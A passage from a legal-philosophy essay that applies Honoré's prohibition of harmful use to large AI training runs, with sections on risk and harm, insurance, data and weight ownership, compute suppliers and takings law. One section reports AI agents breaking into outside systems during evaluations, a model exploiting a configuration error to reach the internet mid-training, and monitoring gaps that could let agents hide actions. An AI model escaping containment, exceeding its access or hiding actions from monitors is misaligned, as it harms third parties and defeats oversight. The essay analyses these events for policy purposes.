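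Nobody in the dispute is arguing about dangerous models, and the same is true in Missoula County, which imposed a one-year moratorium on data centres in July. Drew's *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation* quotes the county's reasons, which include noise, heat, air quality, water and energy use. A residents' group has since drafted more than 70 pages of zoning rules for the county. According to KPAX's *Missoula community members craft proposed data center zoning regulations*, the group called the act its main obstacle and tried to satisfy it by regulating only physical infrastructure and documented effects beyond the site. Such rules closely fit the act's nuisance example, and they would leave a quiet, efficient data centre free to train any model.

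## Whether a risky training run is a harmful use

A data centre can meet every rule about noise and water and still train a model that endangers people. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips trains such a model. Its engineers think the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but nobody gets hurt during the ninety days. Whether the company broke Honoré's prohibition depends on what makes a use harmful.

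On an injury reading, a use is harmful only if it does harm, so the company broke nothing. On a risk reading, a use is harmful if it exposes other people to an unreasonable risk, and the company may have broken the prohibition on the day it switched on the chips. On a legal-danger reading, a use is harmful if the law forbids it because it is dangerous, so the answer depends on whether some statute or legal standard covered the run. (A law against training on Sundays would not count, since its purpose has nothing to do with danger.)

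### Honoré's uninsured driver

Most of Honoré's examples fit all three readings. A man who runs down his neighbour injures him, puts the neighbour's life at unreasonable risk and breaks the law. If anything, Honoré's wording favours the injury reading, because in his examples the building actually collapses and the fireworks set fire to the house.

An uninsured driver may drive for forty years without hitting another car, yet Honoré includes him among the people who exceed an owner's freedom. The injury reading cannot explain this. The risk reading can, but only if the risk includes unpaid losses, because a driver without insurance is about as likely to hit a pedestrian as the same driver with it, but more likely to leave the pedestrian with medical bills that nobody pays. The legal-danger reading fits most easily, since legislatures require insurance to deal with injuries that drivers cause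 and cannot afford to pay for.

One clause in a list of examples is weak evidence for a definition, though it does show that Honoré was willing to restrict a use that injures nobody. A better reason to reject the injury reading is that it gives an owner very little help in deciding what to do, even if it may be an acceptable way to decide who pays for damage. Suppose two companies carry out identical runs with identical precautions, and only one run ends in disaster. On the injury reading, only the unlucky company used its chips harmfully, and neither could have known beforehand whether it was allowed to start.

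Honoré later suggested, in *Responsibility and Fault* (1999), that creating or increasing a risk can ground a duty, and Faraci and Jaworski endorse this. The duty is often to minimise the risk. It applies even to someone who only proposes to act, so it would cover a company still planning its training run.

Honoré mentions creating a risk as an alternative to doing harm, which suggests that he did not regard risk as a kind of harm. He also requires people only to reduce the risk, not to give up the activity, so the company could meet the duty by training carefully. The duty falls on anyone who creates a risk, whether or not they are an owner. The passage therefore supports a duty of care over training, but it does not show that "harmful" meant "risky" in the 1961 essay.

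### Whether risk is itself a harm

If exposing Nadia, the bystander with the insulin pump, to a risk already harms her, the injury reading would forbid many of the same runs as the risk reading. Claire Finkelstein, an American legal philosopher, argued in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that exposure to risk is itself a harm. In her example, a plane with a defective engine lands safely, but the passengers would have preferred to fly on a sound one. She holds that people are worse off when the world is not as they prefer it to be, so the passengers were harmed during the flight even though they landed safely. On her view, if Nadia would have preferred not to be exposed to the company's run, the company harmed her even though her pump never stopped, and it also harmed everyone else it exposed who shares her preference.

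Critics object that this account makes harm far too common. Nearly everything people do puts someone at slight risk, so driving to the shops would harm everyone on the route who would rather be perfectly safe. The account also doesn't easily explain how the risk harms a baby on the plane, who has no preferences about engines, or a thrill-seeker who likes defective ones.

A subtler problem concerns the size of the risk. A passenger may belong both to the group flying on defective planes, half of whom die, and to the group flying on Thursdays, hardly any of whom die. Whether she faces a risk she wanted to avoid seems to depend on which group we put her in. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends Finkelstein's approach against its critics but calls it "widely unpopular" and accepts that the dominant view is against it.

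Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, takes the dominant view in *Risk Harm Interests Rights*, arguing that imposing a risk of physical harm is not in itself a form of harm. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022) supports this view on the grounds that a risk alone does not interfere with anyone's interests. If Nadia's pump works throughout the run and she never hears about the danger, it is hard to point to anything in her life that went worse, and on Perry's view the company's run harmed nobody.

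But Perry also argues that ordinary facts and scientific knowledge alone cannot settle how large a risk one person imposed on another. We also have to decide what someone in that position ought to have known, which is partly a moral question. On this view, a company that skipped its safety tests could not use its own lack of evidence of danger to argue that the risk was small.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Someone who sets a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it. Oberdiek thinks that taking away safe options can harm people without physically injuring them, because they need an adequate range of acceptable options to run their own lives.

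One objection to Oberdiek's argument is that a walker who loses one path usually has others. This objection is weaker for AI, because nobody can avoid a danger that extends to everyone. Another objection is that a trap that works one time in 200 removes the safe option just as completely as one that works half the time. If the mere possibility of harm is enough, almost any training run takes a safe option away from somebody, and the argument cannot separate the dangerous runs from the rest. It implies that the company's uneventful run harmed people if it seriously narrowed their safe choices, which is plausible for a one-in-ten chance of disaster but much less so for one in a billion.

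Perry's view seems to fit the most natural use of the word "harm", but the company may still have done something wrong. Bowen argues that putting people at risk can violate their rights without making them any worse off, and according to the article on the interference objection, too, a risk may be wrongful. Some philosophers go further. For instance, *When the Risk of Harm Harms* holds that deliberately putting people at risk without their consent can deny their moral status and so harm their interest in dignity.

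The dispute matters more for Nadia's chances of winning damages than for the prohibition. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law under which people sue over injuries. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, writes that American courts are "intractably divided" over suits by people who face a risk but have not yet been injured, and thinks such people should get nothing. Even if that is right, a legal system can forbid a use because of its risk without deciding that each person at risk has already suffered a loss. For example, the police may stop a drunk driver before he hits anyone.

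### Which risks are unreasonable

The risk reading cannot forbid every risk, since people may drive even though careful drivers sometimes kill pedestrians. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, sets two conditions for continuing an activity known to be dangerous. The activity must serve a worthwhile end, meaning that being able to do it helps people to live well, and people must manage its dangers by following standards of care. Drivers do this by learning to drive, slowing down in bad weather and not driving drunk.

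Training a useful model could easily meet the first condition. To meet the second, the company would have to take reasonable steps against dangers that someone in its position should recognise, such as the model escaping its test environment. It may then train the model even though some danger remains. But if it leaves out an obvious precaution, it imposes an unreasonable risk even if the run ends well.

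Burri also considers dangers that nobody knows about. If bad breath turned out to cause lung cancer in other people, those who had chatted to their friends before the discovery would not have imposed a risk in the relevant sense, because they had no reason to take care. Likewise, a company is not to blame for a danger that no reasonable developer could have foreseen, but it loses this protection once the danger becomes known.

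### How many deaths a developer could pay for

Compulsory insurance makes driving more acceptable because it ensures that there is money for the victims. Could insurance also make it more acceptable for AI developers to carry out risky training runs?

Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. For the value of preventing a death, we can use the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024, $13.7 million. Officials derive such figures from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. It is not the price of a life, and courts may award more or less, but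 it gives a sense of scale:

$1,250,000,000,000 ÷ $13,700,000 per death ≈ 91,000 deaths

The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 70,000 deaths, using its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, reported in The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026).

These figures overstate what a company could pay victims, because a valuation is what investors think its future is worth, not money it has. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, on revenue of about $10 billion. A company whose model had just killed 91,000 people would probably also lose most of its value.

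Above its limit, the threat of having to pay no longer gives a developer enough reason to take care. Suppose a run has one chance in 1,000 of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, which at $13.7 million each comes to $13.7 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than its whole value, so its own expected loss is only $1.25 billion:

$1,250,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = $1,250,000,000

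A precaution that cost $5 billion and removed the danger would be well worth it for the public, but not worth it for a developer that considered only its own losses.

Compulsory insurance raises the limit by adding the insurer's money, but the insurer can run out of money too. A car insurer collects premiums from millions of drivers, who mostly crash at different times, and it can estimate roughly what to charge from past crashes. An AI insurer would have a handful of large customers and no record of comparable disasters, and it would need $13.7 trillion to cover a million deaths, about eleven times OpenAI's valuation. If the law required full cover, probably no insurer could sell it, and the requirement would amount to a ban. If the law capped the cover, as American law does for nuclear accidents, the victims or the taxpayer would bear the rest, and in either case no payment could compensate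 the dead.

A run that could kill a million people therefore resembles driving uninsured in a world where no insurer can sell a policy. That comparison supports prevention over payment, and it is a problem for the libertarian proposal that a developer could pay everyone for the risk. On the legal-danger reading, however, it remains an argument for a new law, because Honoré's driver breaks an existing rule and the company may not be breaking any.

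### Harm before anyone releases a model

Events in 2026 make it hard to assume that a model can't hurt anyone while it is still in a laboratory. Some defenders of developers' freedom rely on that assumption when they say the prohibition should apply only once a company releases a model.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had also breached outside organisations during evaluations. These were actual intrusions into other people's systems, so they count as harmful on any of the three readings, though they were far less serious than the catastrophe people fear.

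This evidence is about testing, which is a different use of the chips from training. A company might train a model safely and then test it carelessly. A rule against careless testing would deal with that problem without stopping the training.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error during a training run to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI barred internet access and set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about and says it has fixed.

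Developers now train models by letting them carry out tasks with software, as well as by adjusting their weights to fit a store of data. A model that can act during training can do something its developer did not intend, though this would sound impossible to someone who pictured only the older kind of training. The September incident is good evidence that containment can fail during a run, but not that the run injured anyone, and it is little help in estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

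OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to the same report, though not all of them necessarily suffered damage. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

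A training run can be a harmful use even if the danger appears only after training. In Honoré's example, a builder puts up an unsafe building that collapses a year later, and the prohibited use is the construction. Similarly, training is the harmful use if the company has good reason to expect that the finished model will escape or help an attacker whatever anyone does later. If safe storage and careful testing would prevent the harm, the company may train the model but must then take those precautions.

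### Rules that apply before the harm

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training of the most advanced ("frontier") models continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. For a training run, the developer might explain what the model could do if it escaped the developer's control, which barriers would stop it, and the reasons to believe those barriers will work.

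Requiring a safety case fits the risk reading well, because the developer has to address the danger before training starts. It also puts the burden of proof on the party with most of the evidence, whereas Montana's Right to Compute Act puts it on the state. A safety case can still be wrong. A developer that relied on its monitoring before METR and Redwood examined it might have written a persuasive but mistaken one in good faith. The value of a safety case therefore depends a good deal on who checks it, for much the same reason as in the argument about ownership as a force field.

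The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could widely affect the public or the economy, if training it takes more than 10^25 operations. The company's 100,000 chips would pass that threshold in about 2.9 days, a tenth of the time they would need to reach the limit in the imagined Montana permit law.

The company would then have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although it could argue that its model was not dangerous despite its size. The act allows a large training run if the company meets these duties, roughly as traffic law allows driving under certain conditions. On the legal-danger reading, the harmful use would therefore be training in breach of those duties.

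Burri's argument helps explain why a legislature might count operations even though it cares about danger. She doubts that anyone could apply a rule that limited the probability of harm directly. A person with a gentle dog could not say whether walking it for an hour carries more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury. A developer can at least estimate the size of its run in advance. But the threshold, like the imagined Montana permit, matches the danger only roughly.

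### The case that the danger is too uncertain

A developer can accept the risk reading and still deny that catastrophic risk makes training a harmful use. People have carried out an enormous number of training runs, and none has caused a mass disaster. Estimates of the danger from future models therefore rest on argument rather than a record of accidents, and informed people draw very different conclusions from the same arguments.

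Even with more data, the estimated risk of a new training run would depend on which runs it is compared with. It belongs to the class of all training runs, nearly all of them harmless, and to the class of runs larger than any before, which has no history. Burri argues that in such cases there may be no fact of the matter about how large a risk someone imposes. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that risk, understood as a frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime if torts and crimes require harm. Critics of AI regulation could add that a catastrophe from training has no frequency.

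A training run is not a harmful use merely because someone can imagine it causing a disaster. Burri discusses a man who switches on his hall light, which by an extraordinary series of coincidences will send a fatal flash of lightning through the house next door. Nobody thinks that switching on a light is therefore a harmful use of a house. If every conceivable catastrophe counted, owners could do nothing new with their property. Stopping a run can also harm people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that the model would have helped to discover.

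This is a serious argument against treating a large training run as harmful merely because some people fear it, but it works less well as a defence of any particular run. The man at the light switch has no reason to suspect anything, whereas developers have known since 2026 that agents can get out of the environments meant to hold them. Uncertainty about how bad an escape could be, or disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe, does not excuse a company from guarding against escape, just as not knowing the odds of a crash on a given day does not excuse drivers from checking their brakes.

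The argument is strongest for a company that has taken every known precaution but whose opponents still think its model might kill millions. The two sides dispute whether the run is harmful, so calling it either harmful or safe would assume the answer. A legislature may still have good reason to stop the run, given how much could be lost if the opponents are right, but it would have to make its own judgment about an uncertain danger, because Honoré's prohibition does not provide one.

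## Chips, data and rented machines

Even if everyone agrees that a training run is too dangerous to go ahead, we need to know what the developer is using and who owns it before we can apply Honoré's prohibition of harmful use. The chips and the building are material objects, like Honoré's car, and raise no special difficulty. But a run also uses data and produces weights, and many developers train on chips that belong to somebody else.

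### Why debts and copyrights are different

Honoré thought that no question of harmful use arises with debts, and that it is unclear whether the prohibition applies straightforwardly to copyrights.

A person who is owed £1,000 can collect the money, sell the debt or forgive it. A lender who calls in a loan can bankrupt a shopkeeper, but the shopkeeper agreed to pay, and the law does not treat holding him to that as an abuse. If the lender has him beaten up, the wrong is the assault, which would be just as wrong if he owed nothing.

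A copyright is mainly a claim-right that other people not copy a work. An author does not need it to publish her own novel, and anyone may publish Jane Austen's novels, which are out of copyright. If a publisher prints a libellous biography, the harm comes from printing and selling it, whoever owns the copyright. However, a copyright owner can do harm by refusing to let others copy a work. For example, a company might refuse to let hospitals copy its repair manual for an insulin pump. This is not much like driving a car into a gate, which may be why Honoré hesitated.

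### What kind of thing training data is

A developer owns the disks that hold its data as it owns any other object, but it often has no copyright in the information on them. Most generative AI companies take their training material from the internet or other public sources, generally without permission, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) says that these companies have no strong claim to own it. People whose work was copied may object, but their objection is not about danger, and paying them all would not make a training run safer.

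Some data is like a recipe. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus are hazardous to share even if nobody trains a model on them, and following them doesn't use them up. But most training data doesn't instruct anyone to do anything. A model might acquire a dangerous ability from millions of individually harmless web pages.

Training data is best compared to a tool. During training, the chips adjust the weights towards targets that the data supplies, much as molten metal takes its shape from a mould. A metalworker who casts gun parts for a gang is using his mould harmfully, and a developer could use its data harmfully in the same sense. But a mould is in one place at a time and belongs to somebody, whereas the same data can be on a thousand computers at once. Information may therefore work like a tool without anyone being able to own it in the way they own a mould.

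### Whether anybody owns data and weights

English law has long held that nobody can own pure information. Lord Ponsonby, a justice minister, explained why to the House of Lords in November 2024, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 6 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*. People can copy information exactly without affecting the original, so someone who sends a Word document to a friend still has it. A crypto token is different because the technology prevents its holder from spending it twice.

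He was introducing the bill that became the UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which took effect in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025. The law there had traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, such as gold bars, and things in action, such as debts, which the owner can enforce only through a court. The act's one operative section provides that a thing is not prevented from being property merely because it belongs to neither category. It does not declare that any particular digital thing is property, and it leaves the courts to work out what rights an owner of such a thing would have.

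The government's factsheet on the *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill* includes digital files among the things that courts will test case by case, but they seem unlikely to qualify as property. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Law Commission, which recommended the legislation, does not think pure information will ever qualify, because it is "neither rivalrous nor independent". A thing is rivalrous if one person's use of it gets in the way of another's. Another firm, Mishcon de Reya, says this test helps separate digital assets from digital files, which cannot attract property rights. The minister told the Lords that the bill would not help families recover photos from a dead relative's phone, because digital photos are not personal property.

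The weights of a trained model seem to belong with the photos, because they are a file of numbers, and a thief who copies the file leaves the company with a model that works as well as before. The company could argue that secrecy makes the weights exclusive in practice, but secrecy only limits who has a copy, and one leak can end it. A crypto token, by contrast, stays exclusive even when everyone can see the record of who holds it. Even if the weights are not property, the company would still own the disks that store them, and it could rely on the law of confidence, which protects secrets without making them property.

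Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, reach a similar view of American copyright law. They argue that weights probably lack the human author that copyright requires, because an automated process produces them. Even if a court found an author, weights are arguably functional, since they are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not protect procedures. No court had tested these arguments when Henderson and Lemley wrote, so they describe their conclusions only as likely. They add that it is not obvious what AI companies sell users beyond access to compute.

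These doubts matter because some developers publish their weights under licences that forbid harmful uses. Such licences normally depend on copyright. Without it, the developer has at most a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. When copies of Meta's Llama model spread online in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted them, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients disputed the requests. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms on responsible use. They regret that terms against real harms may fail, but they do not want companies to create property rights by declaring them on a website. They think statutes should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones.

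If nobody owns the weights, Honoré's ninth incident of ownership, the prohibition of harmful use, binds no one. Someone who downloads a model has as much of a duty not to hurt people with it as an owner would, but that duty has to come from a background constraint or a statute. This is a point in favour of Waldron's approach. A model that can help to attack a hospital is equally dangerous whether or not a judge has called it property, so the duty not to use it that way should not depend on that ruling.

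Honoré's prohibition still covers most harmful uses of a model indirectly, because a model's weights have to run on a chip and chips have owners. A person who uses a downloaded model on his own computer to attack a hospital is using the computer harmfully.

### One run and three firms

Suppose one firm owns a building and leases it for ten years to a second firm, which fills it with 100,000 chips of its own. A developer then rents the chips for ninety days to carry out a run.

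Honoré provisionally defined ownership as the greatest interest in a thing that a mature legal system recognises. Tenants, hirers and borrowers have lesser interests, made up of some of the owner's incidents, usually for a limited time. The landlord in this example has given up possession of the building until the lease ends, but it collects the rent and will get the building back. The chip owner keeps the right to manage the chips. Honoré described this right as a cluster of powers. His example was a deck chair, whose owner can let other people sit in it, lend it on conditions and decide how it should be cleaned. The developer may use the chips within the terms of the rental.

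The developer may have no property interest in the chips. A cloud customer often connects remotely and has only a contract for a certain amount of processing. That contractual right is a thing in action, like the debts that Honoré thought nobody could use harmfully, but it lets the developer direct 100,000 machines. If the run is a harmful use, the developer is harmfully using chips it doesn't own.

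This is awkward if the prohibition binds only owners, because the firm that designs and starts the run owns neither the chips nor the building. The familiar property law principle that no one can grant more than he has seems to solve the problem. Under this principle, a thief who sells a stolen bicycle ordinarily cannot make the buyer its owner. Similarly, if the chip owner was never free to use its chips for a dangerous run, the developer cannot have acquired that freedom by renting them.

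The conclusion is right, but the principle does not quite prove it. Suppose a man who has lost his driving licence lends his car to a friend who has one. She may drive it although he may not, because her freedom to drive never came from him. He has only waived his claim-right that she keep off the car. Similarly, the chip owner might not know how to contain a powerful model, while the developer has a skilled team and good safeguards. The run could then be a harmful use of the chips if the owner carried it out, but an acceptable use if the developer did.

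The principle does show that the chip owner's permission changes only what the developer owes the chip owner. The developer still owes duties to Nadia, the bystander with the insulin pump, and the chip owner cannot waive them. Whether the run breaches those duties depends on how dangerous it is and what precautions the developer takes.

Honoré's account can extend the prohibition of harmful use to hirers, borrowers and cloud customers if the prohibition applies to anyone free to use a thing. But the duty then looks much more like one of Waldron's background constraints than a special feature of ownership.

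### What a supplier of machines owes

Honoré's prohibition also covers an owner's decisions about who may use a thing. A man who gives his car keys to a drunk friend has managed his car harmfully, even if he stays at home. A chip owner does much the same if it rents machines to a developer it knows is planning a dangerous run without safeguards, though it might say that it only supplies the machines and that the run is the developer's business.

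The supplier usually will not know this much. A car-hire firm checks a customer's driving licence but does not monitor the driving, and a supplier of compute could reasonably check more for a larger job. It can at least tell when a job is large because, as Sastry and colleagues observe, compute is easy to measure.

Finding out what the model is learning is harder and could expose personal data and commercial secrets, both of which Sastry and colleagues treat as serious risks. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and discuss ways to monitor workloads while protecting privacy. They also list requiring cloud providers to report on training runs as a policy option, but they disagreed among themselves about which of their options would be desirable.

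A seller can refuse to sell chips but has no control over them afterwards. A supplier that rents them out can also stop a run halfway through. The building's landlord is in a weaker position than the chip owner, because it may not know who the chip owner's customers are and cannot enter the hall whenever it likes. It should make sure the building is safe and could prohibit unlawful uses in the lease, but it would be unreasonable to expect it to assess each model.

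American officials and legislators have proposed rules for suppliers of computing power. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs by those customers. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports, though he had ordered the identity checks himself in 2021. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to obtain a customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train a model covered by the bill, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

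The Commerce proposal dealt with national security, and a supplier can know exactly who a customer is without knowing whether the customer's model is dangerous. The California bill was closer to what a careful chip owner should do, because it covered the training run and preserved the option of stopping it.

Checks that depend on size will miss some dangerous training. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of further training, through OpenAI's own customer service for training models, produced a version of ChatGPT without its safeguards. That job was too small for any supplier to notice by its size. OpenAI could have tested the altered model because it was running on OpenAI's system, but testing would have been much harder for a firm that only rents out chips.

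### When every chip is harmless alone

The chip owner has one more possible defence. Leaving a single chip out of the ninety-day run would delay its completion by only about 78 seconds:

7,776,000 seconds ÷ 100,000 ≈ 78 seconds

The prohibition applies to uses, and the run is a single use of many chips. The owner therefore can't defend the run by saying that each chip makes almost no difference to the danger, even though that is true. Similarly, when a badly designed building collapses onto the house next door, nobody excuses the builder because each brick was harmless.

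The defence is stronger when the chips have many owners. Suppose 100 firms each rent 1,000 chips to the developer. If one of them refused, the run would take about 22 hours longer, so each firm can say that its refusal would protect nobody.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of every victim. The victims end up in agony, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. That seems right about the torturers, who know what they are contributing to. It applies equally to a firm that knows about the whole run, but a firm that sees only a routine order from an ordinary customer has done nothing comparable. We can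 ask that firm only to make reasonable enquiries.

Developers usually keep their chips in one place because communication between distant sites makes training less efficient, so the firm that connects them is well placed to know what the cluster could do. SB 1047 defined a cluster as a set of machines linked by fast data-centre networking, with a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. If each chip had a maximum of 10^15, 100,000 chips linked this way would just reach the threshold, but the same chips in 100,000 homes would not count. Sastry and colleagues mention physical limits on the networking between chips, which would restrict how chips could be combined but leave each one usable.

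A developer can also divide a run over time, for example by renting chips from five suppliers in turn and carrying the partly trained weights from each to the next. In a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, each supplier would then see only about 6 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 limit in the imagined Montana permit law. Only the developer would know the total. A law that required only suppliers to get permits would therefore be easy to evade. The law would have to bind the developer, and suppliers could help enforce it by reporting to an authority that adds up their figures.

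## Whether a ban takes something the owner had

Suppose a law binds the developer directly and stops the ninety-day run. The company can't use the chips it bought in the way it planned, and it asks the government for compensation. Its claim depends partly on where the limit on dangerous uses comes from. If the company was never free to carry out the run, the law has taken nothing from it, and compensating it would be like paying a man because the police won't let him fire his gun in a crowded street. If it was free to carry out the run until the law passed, it has lost a liberty, but that doesn't settle the claim in its favour, because legislatures often take away liberties and seldom pay for them.

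### The right to security

Honoré's sixth incident, the right to security, is the immunity that lets owners who pay their debts expect to stay owners for as long as they like. He accepted that a state may expropriate property in particular cases, and thought it important that it then pay adequate compensation. But he thought a general power to expropriate would be fatal to ownership as we know it, even if the state always paid compensation.

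The right to security protects the company against losing its chips, but a law against large training runs leaves the company owning them. Taken literally, the right gives the company no claim. That seems too easy on governments, because a state could avoid ever paying compensation by letting people keep their property and forbidding them to do anything with it.

American courts have struggled with this problem for about a century. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", and judges once applied it mainly to seizures. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation that "goes too far" is also a taking, but he gave little guidance on how to tell when one does.

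### Two lots by the sea

The US Supreme Court partly answered this question in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two lots on an island off South Carolina, where he meant to build houses like those next door. Two years later, the state passed a beach protection law that barred him from putting up any permanent habitable building. A trial court found that the law had made the lots worthless and ordered the state to pay him $1,232,387.50. The state's highest court reversed. Lucas had not disputed the legislature's finding that new building near the beach threatened serious public harm, and the court held that a state owes no compensation when it prevents such harm.

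South Carolina was in effect using Honoré's ninth incident as a defence against a claim for money, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the difference between preventing a harm and obtaining a benefit is often "in the eye of the beholder". South Carolina could say that houses would harm the coast, or that empty lots would give the public a nature reserve. If the first description were enough to avoid payment, legislatures would almost never have to pay.

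Scalia held that a state must pay when it deprives land of all economically beneficial use, unless the owner's title never included the forbidden use. To use this exception, the state must show that its existing property and nuisance law already prohibited the use, so that neighbours or the state could have stopped it in court without the new statute. Scalia doubted that South Carolina could show this about an ordinary house, but he left the question to the state's courts.

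Scalia thought a nuclear power plant could be different. If a plant turns out to sit on an earthquake fault, the state may order the owner to remove it without compensating them, even if the land has no other profitable use. In his view, using the land for the plant was always unlawful, although nobody had known about the fault.

This example helps a government that wants to stop a dangerous training run, because it means a limit can apply before anyone has discovered the danger or written a statute about it. Scalia told courts to consider how much harm a use threatens, how valuable it is and how easily either side could avoid the harm. He also accepted that new knowledge can make a previously permitted use unlawful. However, an owner has a stronger case if others in the same position have long done the same thing, or may still do it. A developer whose competitors are free to do equally large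 runs could rely heavily on that.

The company's case is also harder because chips are personal property, the legal term for things other than land. Scalia wrote that owners of personal property ought to know that new regulation might make it "economically worthless", since states have traditionally had a high degree of control over commerce. He cited *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers. He added that his warning applies "at least" where the only productive use of the property is to sell it or to make it for sale. The company could reasonably reply that its chips earn money by calculating, but "at least" leaves room for a court to apply the warning to chips anyway.

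### A nuclear plant that never opened

The closest precedent for a ban on dangerous training involves a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Allied-General Nuclear Services began building it at Barnwell, South Carolina, in 1971. The plant would have separated plutonium from spent fuel so that power stations could reuse it, but plutonium can also be used in bombs. Allied-General had a permit to build the plant but needed a separate licence to operate it. By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not grant an operating licence if it believed the licence would threaten national security or public safety.

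In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reprocessing plant. In April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely, and in December the Commission ended most of its licensing proceedings. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but Allied-General sued the government for $500 million instead of trying to reopen its application.

Allied-General lost in both the trial court and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many money claims against the US government. The US Justice Department's brief in *Allied-General Nuclear Services, et al., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1988) quotes the Federal Circuit's two grounds. First, against reasonable regulation, "no one has a legally protected right to use property" in a way that endangers the public. Second, Allied-General had built the plant under a law that forbade operating it without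 a licence, and so had accepted the risk of not getting one. Officials had encouraged the project but had never promised a licence.

The public-safety ground is almost exactly what an opponent of dangerous training would want a court to adopt. It also covers harm done by other people, since the fear was that foreign governments or terrorists would build weapons, and the danger from a model that thieves might copy is similar. But the Federal Circuit ruled four years before *Lucas* and relied on the older harmful-use cases that Scalia later reinterpreted. Its reasoning is now safest where the owner keeps some valuable use of the property, or where existing law already prohibited the danger.

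The licensing argument is weaker against the company with 100,000 chips if no licensing law existed when it bought them. The date of purchase can matter a great deal. Judge Yannello, the trial judge in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, relied on a Supreme Court case about Monsanto, which had given the government trade secrets about its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978 the law promised to keep such data confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Data that Monsanto submitted after Congress changed the law had no such protection. If Congress introduced licences for training, companies that bought chips afterwards would have a much weaker claim than those that had bought them before.

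Even the earlier buyers might struggle to say that regulation surprised them, since OpenAI itself called for safety cases in September 2026. They would still have a stronger claim than the gun importer in the Federal Circuit's *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993). The court held that a firm cannot acquire a protected property interest when it voluntarily enters a field that the government has pervasively controlled from the start, and the US government has not controlled AI development that way.

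Yannello also found, for the purposes of his ruling, that the government had given up domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" to encourage other countries to do the same. Allied-General still received no compensation. A government might halt AI training for the same reason. It would then be using the company's restraint to obtain a diplomatic benefit, and it would be strange to say that owning chips never included the freedom to use them in ways that weaken the government's negotiating position.

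Suppliers would have an even weaker claim than developers. NL Industries had built an expensive fleet of equipment to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and Carter's decision made the fleet useless. As Judge Nichols explained in *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States* (1988), the government had acted against the plant and not against the carrier, and losing a customer is not a taking. A firm that rents its chips to a developer would probably lose for the same reason if a law stopped the developer's run.

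Owning a valuable machine does not guarantee a protected right to use it for the purpose that makes it valuable. Even after courts have identified something as property, they have to ask whether the claimant holds a compensable interest, according to an article for the Federal Bar Association (2007). In *American Pelagic Fishing Company, L.P. v. United States*, Judge Schall (2004) overturned a trial court's award of about $37.3 million to a fishing company because the government had taken no property interest that the law recognises. Owning a ship did not give the company a right to fish in federal waters.

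### Three orders about the same chips

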